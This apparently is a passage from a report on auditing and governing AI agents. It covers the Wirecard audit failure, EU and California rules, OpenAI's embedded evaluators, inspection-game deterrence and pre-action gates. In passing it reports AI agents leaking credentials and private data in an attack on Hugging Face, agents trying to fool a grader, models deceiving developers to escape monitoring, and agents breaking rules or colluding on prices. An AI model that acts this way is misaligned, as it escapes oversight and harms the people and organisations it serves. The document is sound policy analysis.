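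The law may not have required OpenAI to give outsiders access. The Next Web points out that the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but only once a model is placed on the market, and the research model never was. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to require companies to publish agents' traces, showing what engineers asked for and what the agents did. Outsiders would then no longer depend on an invitation. But the agents in this case had posted working credentials and data from private databases on their message board, so someone would still have to decide what to remove before publication.

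## Who checks the evidence, and what may they see?

Outside investigators saw OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's invitation and on its terms. Financial auditors are in a stronger position because the law entitles them to inspect the books of the companies they audit, but they can still approve accounts that are badly wrong. In June 2020, the German payments company Wirecard disclosed that €1.9 billion of the cash in its accounts did not exist, and filed for insolvency the same month. The accounting firm EY had audited Wirecard for about a decade without finding a serious problem.

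### The bank that nobody asked

Wirecard said that partner companies in Asia processed card payments on its behalf, and that a trustee kept the resulting cash in accounts at OCBC, a bank in Singapore. An auditor would normally check such a claim by writing to the bank. According to The Irish Times' *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years*, Wirecard's auditor, EY, did not do this for 2016 to 2018 and relied instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard. A person briefed on the details said that Wirecard had no relationship with OCBC and that the trustee had no such account there. Writing to the bank could therefore have exposed the fraud.

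In March 2016 the trustee, a Singapore firm called Citadelle, accidentally told EY the truth. The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023) reports that Citadelle's director wrote to EY that the firm had held no money for Wirecard or its subsidiaries at the end of 2015. When EY asked Wirecard to explain, the company's head of accounting replied that the trustee had meant only "direct cash" and not "trustee cash", and that EY would surely receive a second confirmation.

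The second confirmation arrived the same day. According to *2 men convicted of falsifying accounts linked to collapsed payments company Wirecard* (Alkhatib, 2025), Wirecard's chief operating officer, Jan Marsalek, had sent the director the wording for it. In September 2025, a Singapore court convicted the director of issuing 13 false confirmations between 2016 and 2018, totalling nearly €1.1 billion.

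EY also had doubts about one of the Asian partners, PayEasy in the Philippines, which supposedly owed Wirecard €62.5 million at the end of 2014. A report for the German parliament by the accounting firm Rödl & Partner (2021) reconstructs the episode from EY's files. A colleague in the Philippines visited the address Wirecard had supplied and learned that PayEasy had moved out. EY apparently raised this with Wirecard's management. On 13 March 2015, Marsalek received an email from somebody who claimed to be PayEasy's financial controller and blamed out-of-date public records. He forwarded it to the chief financial officer, who forwarded it to EY, all within about half an hour. The files contain no sign that EY checked the email, and EY concluded that it had no objections.

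Rödl & Partner treat that email as an internal Wirecard document because EY received it only through Wirecard's management. The same set of files contained another warning, a bank statement showing a €23 million payment towards PayEasy's debt. EY noted that the payer was an unknown third party but recorded no further steps.

EY said in its defence that this was an elaborate fraud involving several parties, which "even the most robust audit procedures may not uncover". That is partly convincing, because a corrupt trustee is harder to catch than a forged letter. EY also said that Singapore's bank secrecy laws obliged it to rely on the trustee. This is less convincing, because a customer can normally give its bank permission to answer an auditor, and a refusal to do so would have been informative. An auditor that can't obtain good evidence can also say so in its opinion.

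Wirecard's supervisory board hired another firm, KPMG, in October 2019 to investigate allegations in the press. The following April, KPMG (2020) reported that it had not received bank confirmations for the trust accounts, and that almost all the documents it did receive were electronic copies whose authenticity it could not verify. The partner in charge later told German MPs that the work "was not rocket science", according to the NZ Herald. By the time of KPMG's report, Wirecard had claimed that the money had moved to banks in the Philippines. In June, those banks told EY that its paperwork was spurious and the accounts did not exist.

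The criminal case in Munich is still open. Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, says the Asian business was real and that others stole the profits. In September 2026 the presiding judge said the court had found no indication that the business existed, according to dpa-AFX's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026). Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026) says the court expects to give a verdict on 14 January.

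### Keeping evidence out of the checked party's hands

Evidence should reach the checker without passing through the party being checked. Hansrudi Lenz, a professor of accounting, told the Financial Times that an auditor needs full control over how a confirmation is delivered. EY seemed to have several channels of evidence about Wirecard's cash, but people at the company could influence all of them, so asking for more screenshots or letters from the trustee would not have helped.

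A direct request can also reach the wrong person if the checked party supplies the address. Auditors of Parmalat, an Italian company that collapsed in 2003, did send a request to confirm an account, but the address Parmalat had given them belonged to one of its own lawyers (Fortune, 2020). The checker therefore has to find the source independently as well as contact it directly. It should also ask whether the source has any reason to lie. Citadelle was a separate company, but its director was willing to sign what Marsalek sent him.

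The hospital's auditor could apply this rule easily. If the vendor says its software runs on a cloud company's guarded machines, the auditor should ask the cloud company, using contact details from that company's own website. The auditor should also collect the network log from the gateway, not from a spreadsheet the vendor prepared. The rule matters less for reports signed by a processor, since the vendor can't alter them on the way. But the vendor could still choose which reports to pass on, so the auditor needs another way to know how many there should be.

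How an auditor is paid is a more obvious worry than how the evidence is delivered. EY earned nearly €10 million from auditing Wirecard over the decade, and an auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to accept weak answers. But KPMG was also working for a client, Wirecard's supervisory board, and it still refused to confirm the cash. One difference is that the board had hired KPMG to test particular accusations, so "not confirmed" was a normal result, whereas the same finding would have put EY's long relationship with Wirecard at risk.

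### What European law requires companies to record

An auditor can examine only records that somebody has kept. Most record-keeping duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to *high-risk* systems. These include AI for listed uses, such as sorting emergency patients or job applicants, and AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Under the Act, the company that supplies a system is its provider, and the organisation that uses it is its deployer.

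| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it automatically logs events that help people identify risks and monitor its operation |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell the provider and the authorities about serious incidents |
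| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to a national authority, usually within 15 days, within 10 after a death, and within two in certain cases such as serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

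These rules would give investigators more evidence, because the provider and the deployer may each hold logs that investigators can compare. A national authority can demand the provider's logs and, under stricter conditions, its source code. A provider has the most reason to alter evidence just after an incident, and Article 73 bars it from changing the system in ways that could affect later analysis until it has informed the authorities.

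But Article 12 does not require the logs to be tamper-evident, so a provider could comply with an ordinary text file. Six months is also a short retention period. Citadelle issued its first false confirmations in 2016, and the fraud became public in 2020. An authority that opened a comparable case about an AI system might find that the provider had lawfully deleted all the relevant logs. Other laws or a contract may require longer retention.

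The hospital's agent might not count as high-risk even if the hospital were in the EU. Drafting discharge letters and correcting records are not obviously among the listed uses, and the software may not qualify as a medical device. A hospital that wants logs should therefore ask for them in its contract rather than assume the law will require them.

The Act has separate rules for *general-purpose models*, such as the large language models behind most agents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from the developer and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The evaluators can ask for access through the model's ordinary interface or by other technical means, including its source code. The Commission can require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from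 the market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers come closer to a financial auditor's right of inspection than anything a company offers voluntarily. But they are investigative powers, which the Commission doesn't have to use on every model. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the Act recommends but does not require that large developers bring in outside evaluators.

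### Models that never reach the market

The Act's duties on general-purpose models generally begin only when a model goes on the EU market, so they may not have covered the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Critics argue that this gap leaves out some of the most dangerous models. A developer may use its newest model internally for months to write code, run experiments or train other models, and an agent running on that model can do harm during that time.

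The Act's text partly supports the critics. It exempts research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market. Under its preamble, the duties on models should also not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

Under those conditions, a regulator could argue that an internal model is essential to a company's product if it writes most of the product's code. An agent that steals personal data during a test might also affect people's rights. Nobody can be sure how a court would rule, and a developer deciding whether to report an incident will probably prefer the narrower reading.

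California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, addresses internal use more directly. It requires the largest developers to send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These are normally due every three months, although developers can propose another reasonable schedule. The law shows that a legislature can cover internal models before any product launch. But the developer writes both the assessment and the summary, so the office receives an attestation about systems that outsiders may never have examined.

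SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. One kind is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The definition excludes deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it. This is sensible, because developers should be able to test for bad behaviour without reporting every instance they provoke, but it also gives them discretion over what counts as such an evaluation. For example, the agents that tried to fool an imagined grader in July were taking a test designed to measure hacking, not deception.

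### Who must accept an audit

A party that is legally required to report on itself still controls what the report says. Requiring it to accept an audit goes further, but American lawmakers have been slower to do so. At the end of September 2026, NPR reported that no law yet both required outside evaluations of AI models and specified how extensive they should be. SB 315 in Illinois provides for annual audits, but only from 2028. The FRONTIER Act, which would also address audits, is still a bill.

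California's legislators have considered two ways of organising auditors. An early version of SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over injuries and damage. This would have given developers a reason to be audited without compelling them. It would also have created a risk similar to the one at Wirecard, because a developer that could choose its certifier would be tempted to choose a lenient one. The attorney general would have had to spot lenient certifiers and withdraw their approval.

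AB 1405, as introduced, would have made auditors enrol with a state agency before carrying out any AI audit that state law required, and would have let the public report auditors' misconduct. A register would help a buyer find out who an auditor is and whether people have complained, but it wouldn't give the auditor access to anything.

Legislators who require an audit also have to decide which records the auditor may demand, who selects the auditor and who pays. Developers could fund the audit without controlling it if, for example, they paid a fee to a regulator and the regulator appointed the auditor. Developers would pay about the same, but the auditor would no longer lose business by reporting problems.

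For now, the main US commitment is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. Trump called the pledge "morally binding", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*.

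The Accord leaves each company to negotiate with its own evaluators, and evaluators told NPR that they have no common standards for working with developers or for what goes into their reports. The companies have most of the bargaining power. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model in five business days before its release but had only four. An independent evaluation often needs at least 20, according to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and disclosed the shortage of time, so readers can at least judge how far to trust the results.

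### How much assurance an audit gives

Readers of an audit report need to know how thorough the audit was. In January 2026, Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, and more than 30 co-authors proposed *AI Assurance Levels* to express this as a number from 1 to 4. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* describes Level 1 as roughly current practice, in which outsiders carry out limited tests with restricted access, and Level 4 as "treaty-grade" assurance, reliable enough for states to base an international agreement on.

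A Level 1 audit would let the hospital conclude that a competent outsider had tested a particular version of the model and found certain problems, or failed to find them in the time available. The hospital could not use the audit to draw conclusions about later versions or about how the developer uses the model internally. It would have to assume that the developer had been broadly honest about what it supplied.

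At Level 4, a reader could rely on the result even if the developer had tried to deceive the auditor, so a government could accept an audit of a rival's systems. No one can offer this today for large AI models, because the technical methods for checking a determined state's data centres are still unproven. At the levels in between, as the auditor gained more access and relied less on the developer's word, a reader could draw broader conclusions.

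A scale like this would make it harder for a company to call four days of testing an independent audit without giving further detail. It would work only if someone outside the company assigned the level. A single number could also hide important differences, since an auditor might have excellent access to a model but none to the meetings where managers decide whether to release it.

Brundage expects customers and insurers to demand audits even if governments do not. A hospital group could make an audit a condition of buying an agent, and an insurer could refuse cover without one. He founded AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits and has raised $7.5 million. Its donors include an AI insurance company and employees of leading AI developers. Brundage sees the employees' donations as a sign that insiders want more accountability. The donations also illustrate how few people with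 money and an interest in this subject are entirely outside the industry.

### Four evaluators inside OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's, after Anthropic had made a similar promise. Such evaluators are *embedded*, meaning they work inside the company for a period instead of only testing a finished model from outside. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord.

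| Evaluator | What it will examine | What it may see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect this | Selected models, intermediate versions, code, training data and monitoring records, plus staff whom OpenAI selects |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by reward | Intermediate versions from that run, transcripts of training and tests, and monitoring records |
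| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests after training are good enough | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents and some researchers |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | What Goodfire calls "deep access" to internal models and systems |

The terms differ a good deal. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, while Transluce's first assessment will last six weeks. METR can set its own priorities and decide which searches and experiments to run, but only within the chosen training run. The scope of a second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, has not yet been agreed. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* compares Goodfire's role to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for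 more than $5 billion. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but customers should not treat it as an audit.

Apollo has published the most detailed terms. It will examine four claims:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers.
- Demanding tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

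These claims are much better than a general claim that a model is safe, because evidence could contradict each of them. The third is about what models have done. Apollo could settle it if the records were complete, but it will have to work from the records and periods it has agreed on with OpenAI.

OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that it has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. That promise is useful but hard to enforce, since an embarrassing document may also contain a genuine secret. Apollo can suggest employees to interview, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, but OpenAI chooses them.

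Under an unusual rule in the agreement, Apollo can't publish what an employee says in those interviews unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule prevents a careless remark from becoming a published finding, but it also means that an account Apollo can't confirm independently may reach the public only if OpenAI attests to it. Readers should look for any refusals that Apollo reports, because a refusal on an important point would be informative.

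OpenAI can also ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence from its two reports, but Apollo can state how the redactions affect its conclusions. This improves on a pilot earlier in the year, in which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring system. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public received a broad summary, and that the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. Transluce is under a stricter limit than Apollo on one subject, because it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The public will therefore learn least about these models, which the law is also most likely to miss.

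### Is this access like an employee's?

By most accounts, the outside assessments of OpenAI are too limited. In October, METR wrote that outside researchers would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that METR's first assessment is narrower than METR had proposed. thezvi points out that the evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Transluce's second assessment, planned for early 2027, would come closest to doing so, because it would look at how test results influence decisions to release a model.

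Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) goes further and argues that an investigation isn't independent if the company has the final say over much of what is investigated. The comparison with Wirecard supports part of this criticism. If OpenAI picks the interviewees and the models, some of the evidence passes through the company being checked, and the evaluator can't be sure that what it sees is representative. But EY gave its approval without telling readers how weak its evidence was, whereas Apollo has said in advance where its access ends and can report what it couldn't assess.

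OpenAI says that it is balancing deep access against security and confidentiality, and that these are the first assessments of a longer programme. Reuters has reported that AI companies fear evaluators' staff could take proprietary information to rivals. That concern is reasonable, but it doesn't justify every restriction. An evaluator could read messages on a device that never leaves the building, as METR and Redwood's researchers did with code and documents during the pilot. OpenAI could also let evaluators choose interviewees at random from an agreed list of teams, while keeping the right to object to particular names if it gives reasons.

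In mid-September, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would be its first embedded evaluator. NPR reports that Accenture's evaluators will have access like an employee's, which is broader than the access OpenAI has granted. But Accenture has a business arrangement with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to large companies, so a critical report might hurt sales that Accenture is trying to make. The companies' press releases did not address this conflict of interest, and Anthropic did not respond to NPR's questions about it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's arrangements suggest that an evaluator with broader access is not necessarily more independent.

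METR is financially much more independent than Accenture, as it says it takes nothing from AI companies except free computing and use of their models. But it has disclosed other ties: it works in a shared research centre that also hosts staff of AI companies, and some people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with such staff. Robin Bloomfield, who has long experience of assessing nuclear safety, told NPR that such ties are hard to avoid because anyone with the necessary expertise has probably had contact with the industry. Disclosure lets readers take these ties into account. It would be more reassuring if a second team without them could repeat the work, which is one reason it matters how much evidence OpenAI lets evaluators publish.

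### The dismissals of October 2026

Evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. On 1 October, OpenAI said it had dismissed three researchers for mishandling sensitive information, partly in connection with an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. The three, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, had all worked on safety or alignment, and two had helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

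The researchers dispute OpenAI's explanation. In an open letter, summarised in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they wrote that they had followed the working norms of the time and had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. They denied being the source of a press leak. Balesni wrote separately that OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He said he had never shared the company's intellectual property and called the stated reason a pretext.

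OpenAI replied on 9 October that its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. In its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that it had never dismissed anyone for doing so. It also agreed with the researchers' call for continued work with outside evaluators. OpenAI said it generally keeps employment matters private, and it did not describe the further breach.

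An outsider can't settle this dispute from the two statements. A company has a legitimate interest in punishing the misuse of confidential information, and its silence about the details may protect the former employees as well as itself. But OpenAI conducted the investigation, judged the result and decided what to release, so its statement deserves about as much weight as any other unsupported attestation. Balesni worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR six weeks later, although all three researchers regard the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise.

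The dismissals could discourage other employees, whatever the reason for them was. An OpenAI researcher who wants to tell an evaluator about a problem now has to judge which conversations the company permits, and may decide to say nothing. Clear written rules about what staff can share with embedded evaluators would make that silence less likely. SB 53 gives legal protection to certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to responsible people inside the company, but not for reports to a non-profit evaluator.

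Courts and regulators can obtain evidence without a company's invitation. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general claimed that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The Federal Trade Commission has also opened a broad investigation of AI companies. Each side in a lawsuit can normally demand relevant documents from the other and compel witnesses to testify under oath, so the state's lawyers may eventually see internal messages that the embedded evaluators cannot. That access comes only after the alleged harm, and a court may keep much of the material confidential.

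## When is evidence enough without the power to stop the act?

Most logs and audit reports, like evidence from a lawsuit, arrive too late to prevent the act they describe. Some researchers conclude that such evidence is no use for governing an AI agent. Others reply that societies have long relied on roughly this kind of evidence to govern doctors and other experts.

### Can a record govern anything?

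Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, argues that evidence can't be enough without the power to stop the act. Faramesh is a software layer that sits between an agent and the systems it acts on. The agent can plan freely, but each action it proposes goes first to a decision function, which permits, defers or denies it. If the function fails or times out, the action doesn't run. A log can't stop an action, because by the time the entry exists, the refund has gone out or the database has changed. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, agree that a decision made after the effect is "not a control but a report". Both papers come from companies that build systems for checking actions before they run.

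Logging may deter violations it can't block, just as a speed camera leads many drivers to slow down even though it can't stop a car. Fatmi compares logging with Faramesh on four properties, including whether an agent can bypass the mechanism and whether the mechanism refuses actions by default. Logging fails because these are properties of a checkpoint. The comparison doesn't show whether logging combined with penalties would reduce violations.

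Fatmi also says that logs can't show whether a different policy would have allowed an act, because they don't record the proposed action and the circumstances of the decision. That is a fair criticism of ordinary logs, but designers can add this information. The Agent Flight Recorder already stores what the model proposed and which rules the software checked.

The best case for the other side is *The Open-Box Fallacy*, an anonymous paper submitted to the 2026 NeurIPS conference. It points out that nobody needs a theory of a surgeon's cognition before letting her operate. Hospitals and licensing bodies rely on examinations, supervised practice, monitoring of results, liability for malpractice and a procedure for withdrawing her licence. The paper proposes six requirements for deploying an AI system:

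- permission covers a specific use
- outsiders can check the outputs
- somebody monitors the system after release
- a named party is responsible
- people affected can appeal
- somebody can withdraw permission

If any required item is missing, the system shouldn't be deployed, however well it does on the others. Permission has to cover a specific use because ability varies widely between similar tasks. The paper cites a field experiment in which AI helped consultants with many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to solve one that was beyond the AI's ability. By this reasoning, a hospital that approves an agent for drafting letters would need to approve it separately for correcting records.

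Medicine does authorise systems that nobody fully understands, but the paper's own evidence shows that it often neglects the monitoring that is supposed to make this safe, so the precedent is weaker than it sounds. Of 692 AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, only 62 (9%) had documents that included a forward-looking study of performance after release. Under the paper's proposal, a gap like this would block authorisation.

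An agent also differs from a surgeon, who fears losing her licence and treats one patient at a time. A fault in an agent may repeat in every copy before anyone reviews the first case.

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) raises a different objection, that regulators now ask for assurances that tests of behaviour can't provide. It proposes that the pre-release access developers voluntarily give outsiders should include models' internal mechanisms. Like Santos-Grueiro's argument about behavioural tests, this objection is weaker against rules about acts.

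The two sides disagree less than they seem. *The Open-Box Fallacy* mainly opposes the demand that somebody explain a model's internals before anyone uses it, and Fatmi makes no such demand. A licence is also a kind of gate, although it is granted once for a whole type of work instead of for each act. *The Open-Box Fallacy* also observes that existing rules in medicine, credit and similar fields don't treat unreviewed automated output as sufficient for irreversible actions. The practical question is which acts somebody must be able to refuse in advance, and the answer depends largely on whether penalties deter the party concerned and whether anyone can undo the harm in time.

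These questions match the inspector's aims in *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004), which are to deter violations and, if one happens anyway, to detect it as soon as possible and with the highest possible probability.

### When a violation does not pay

Let *G* be what a party gains from a violation that nobody detects, *L* what it loses if somebody catches it, and *p* the probability of being caught. Its expected return is

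(1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *L*

This is negative, so the violation doesn't pay, when

*p* > *G* / (*G* + *L*)

If a violator gains 1 when undetected and loses 9 when caught, catching slightly more than one violation in ten is enough to deter violations. Weak monitoring can therefore work when penalties are heavy.

Now suppose the violator can't lose more than 1, perhaps because that is all the money it has. The threshold rises to 1/2. If it can lose only 0.25, the threshold is 4/5. A court could still announce a penalty of 9, but that would make no difference to a company that would go bankrupt long before paying it.

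The probability *p* must account for every step between a violation and its penalty. Suppose the hospital's log would reveal 60% of violations, somebody reads the log in half of all months, and the hospital enforces the penalty in half of the cases it confirms. Then *p* is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 15%. That is enough to deter a vendor that could lose 9, but far too low to deter one that could lose only 1. Reading the log every month would double *p* here, while making the log perfect would raise it only to 25%.

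*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) examines laws that require parties who can't pay for harm they cause to hold a minimum amount of assets or to buy insurance. Insurance tends to improve their incentives if the insurer can observe how careful they are, but it weakens them if the insurer can't, and asset requirements may then work better. Insurers may struggle to judge how careful the vendor of an opaque agent has been, so a hospital might do better to require a deposit from the vendor. Either requirement can also exclude small vendors that would have behaved well.

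Deterrence depends on how likely the violator thinks an inspection is, so a verifier has reason to announce the odds of inspection in advance and keep the dates secret. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses an inspector with a limited number of inspections and finds that, if the inspector can commit to a suitable random strategy, the other party will act legally as long as inspections remain. The hospital should therefore not let its vendor find out that the year's last audit is over.

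A regime can meet the deterrence condition and still catch few of the violations that occur. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause the development of advanced AI. In the main example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply. A country that secretly resumes development gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't respond in time, and 1.0 if the rival catches it and the race starts again. Cheating therefore gains 0.7 or loses 1.5, so a country is deterred if its chance of being caught in time is above 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

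At that level of monitoring, a country that cheated would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting this to 10% would require monitoring about six times as intense, which is more than three times the most that either country would pay for in Gan's example. These figures depend on assumed payoffs, and Gan says there is no evidence to guide the values behind them. But this high success rate matters for any regime that relies on deterrence, because a leader who miscalculates or doesn't care about the penalty will probably get away with cheating.

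### A party that may not respond to penalties

The condition fits companies and states fairly well. They have assets to lose, usually expect to exist next year, and have people who can weigh the gain against the risk. An AI agent has nothing comparable to lose and may not weigh a penalty at all.

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested how penalties affect twelve language models acting as a company's purchasing assistant. The models had to choose a toner cartridge supplier, and an environmental rule required certified suppliers for purchases above $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so breaking the rule saved $2,400.

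When the instructions stated the rule as a command and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time. When the instructions added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, five models still complied every time, but compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for Gemma 4 31B. With a likely audit and a fine of $7,200, Gemini 3 Flash returned to 100%. Okamoto and colleagues ran each condition only 25 times, so the figures could be off by about ten points, but that can't explain drops this large.

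Gemini's response to the two fines fits the formula. A fine of $2,400 only cancels the saving, so a company certain to be caught would be no worse off than if it had complied. With a fine of $7,200, breaking the rule loses money on average once the chance of being caught exceeds one in three. The formula doesn't explain why the model complied fully when nobody mentioned a fine. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centres, where a fine for late pickups made parents late more often, apparently because they saw it as a price.

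The company would pay the fine in this experiment, so the results show that some models weigh penalties on their employer's behalf, but not that any model would avoid a penalty to itself. Penalties were also easily outweighed. When the instructions described the rule neutrally with a small fine and the user mentioned an urgent deadline, each of the twelve models followed the rule in 9% of cases or fewer.

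Two other experiments tested penalties on the agents themselves. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) used a game in which four players choose how much to put into a shared pot and can punish each other. When people play, the option to punish raises contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens out of a possible 20. With language models, it lowered them by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that fines generally had only a minor effect on collusion between AI agents that set prices, but the fines were only a few percent of total profit and may have been too small. The paper also notes that other researchers found a larger improvement in a different market game.

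These are games with play money, and a model trained on their results might learn to avoid penalties. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests sanctions for agents. A developer could lower the reward of an agent that is still learning, and an operator could reject an agent's outputs, restrict its access or exclude it from certain tasks. These measures may work, but by retraining the agent or stopping it from acting, not by making it fear punishment. Both require control that a hospital renting an agent often lacks.

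The evidence shows that agents' response to penalties depends on the model and the wording, so nobody can safely assume that a particular value of *p* will deter an agent. This is another reason to penalise the vendor, which can test how several models behave under deadline pressure and choose the one that complies most reliably. Penalising the vendor still doesn't deal with the faults it fails to find.

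### When the response comes in time

If penalties don't prevent a violation, records can still limit the harm, provided that somebody acts on them soon enough. Let *D* be the time from the act until somebody detects it, *A* the time they then need to respond, and *H* the time until the harm becomes irreversible. The response works only if

*D* + *A* < *H*

Suppose the hospital's agent pays the wrong supplier, and the bank can recall a payment for 24 hours. The finance team compares the agent's payments with approved invoices once a day and needs four hours to arrange a recall. If the agent makes the payment just after one check, the team may not notice it until almost 24 hours later, when it is too late to arrange a recall. To be sure of recalling any payment, the team has to check at least every 20 hours. If it checks every eight hours, it can recall any wrong payment within 12 hours, which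 leaves another 12 hours for a mistake or a slow reply from the bank.

A data leak allows much less time. At 100 megabits a second, an agent could send five gigabytes of patient records to an outside server in under seven minutes. If an alarm goes off after two minutes and a technician needs 15 more to cut the connection, all the records will have been sent. An automatic cut-off at two minutes would stop 70% of the data from leaving. But no response can recover a record that has already left, so for any single patient *H* is practically zero.

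Better detection doesn't help if *A* is the problem. OpenAI's staff knew about the agents' message board two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face but decided not to stop the test. A deployer should therefore decide in advance who can shut a system down and what evidence justifies doing so. *The Open-Box Fallacy* recommends that deployers document both, along with how long they take to act once a threshold is crossed. Oswal and Cadeddu describe a kill switch that their software checks before every action, so that an order to stop takes effect at the agent's next step rather than when its credentials expire.

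The time available to detect cheating can also shrink during a pause, even if neither country's visible ability changes. In Gan's main example, one country starts the pause six months behind the other. If it secretly resumed work at once, it would need 12 months to catch up. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret programme that started later would progress faster. Catching up would take 8.6 months if the programme started a year into the pause, and 5.7 months if it started after two years. An inspectorate that takes ten months to detect cheating would therefore be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

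A slow response makes this worse. In the example, both countries have reason to keep the agreement until month 18.9 if the leader can restart its programme immediately, but only until month 10.9 if restarting takes two months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the month 18.9 limit to month 31.8. Gan doesn't present these figures as estimates of how long a real treaty would last. Gan also assumes in the model that being overtaken, even briefly, is a serious loss. In the same calibration, a follower that cheated from the start would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would still be first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

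An agent that exports a hospital's patient records may fail both the deterrence condition and the time condition. The hospital then needs some way to refuse the export, even if it can't control the agent.

### Evidence demanded before the act

A gate gives the hospital that power at one point. In Salfeld-Nebgen's version, the agent keeps full freedom to plan but has no authority to carry out certain high-risk actions. To get permission, it has to collect signed evidence from independent sources and present it to a program called the hub. One of the paper's examples is an agent that has finished a new software feature and wants to install it on a company's live system:

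1. *The request.* The agent tells the hub what it wants to do. The hub issues an *intent identifier*, an unpredictable label for this request alone, and lists the evidence it requires.
2. *The attestations.* The agent takes the identifier to three separate services. One tests the code, one keeps the record of code reviews, and one scans for security flaws. Each signs its findings with its own key. The testing service, for example, attests that the code passed and that the tests covered 94.2% of it.
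3. *The expiry.* Each signed statement includes the intent identifier and a time after which it is no longer valid. The hub rejects a statement that is late, belongs to another request or has an invalid signature. It also rejects the request if a statement is missing.
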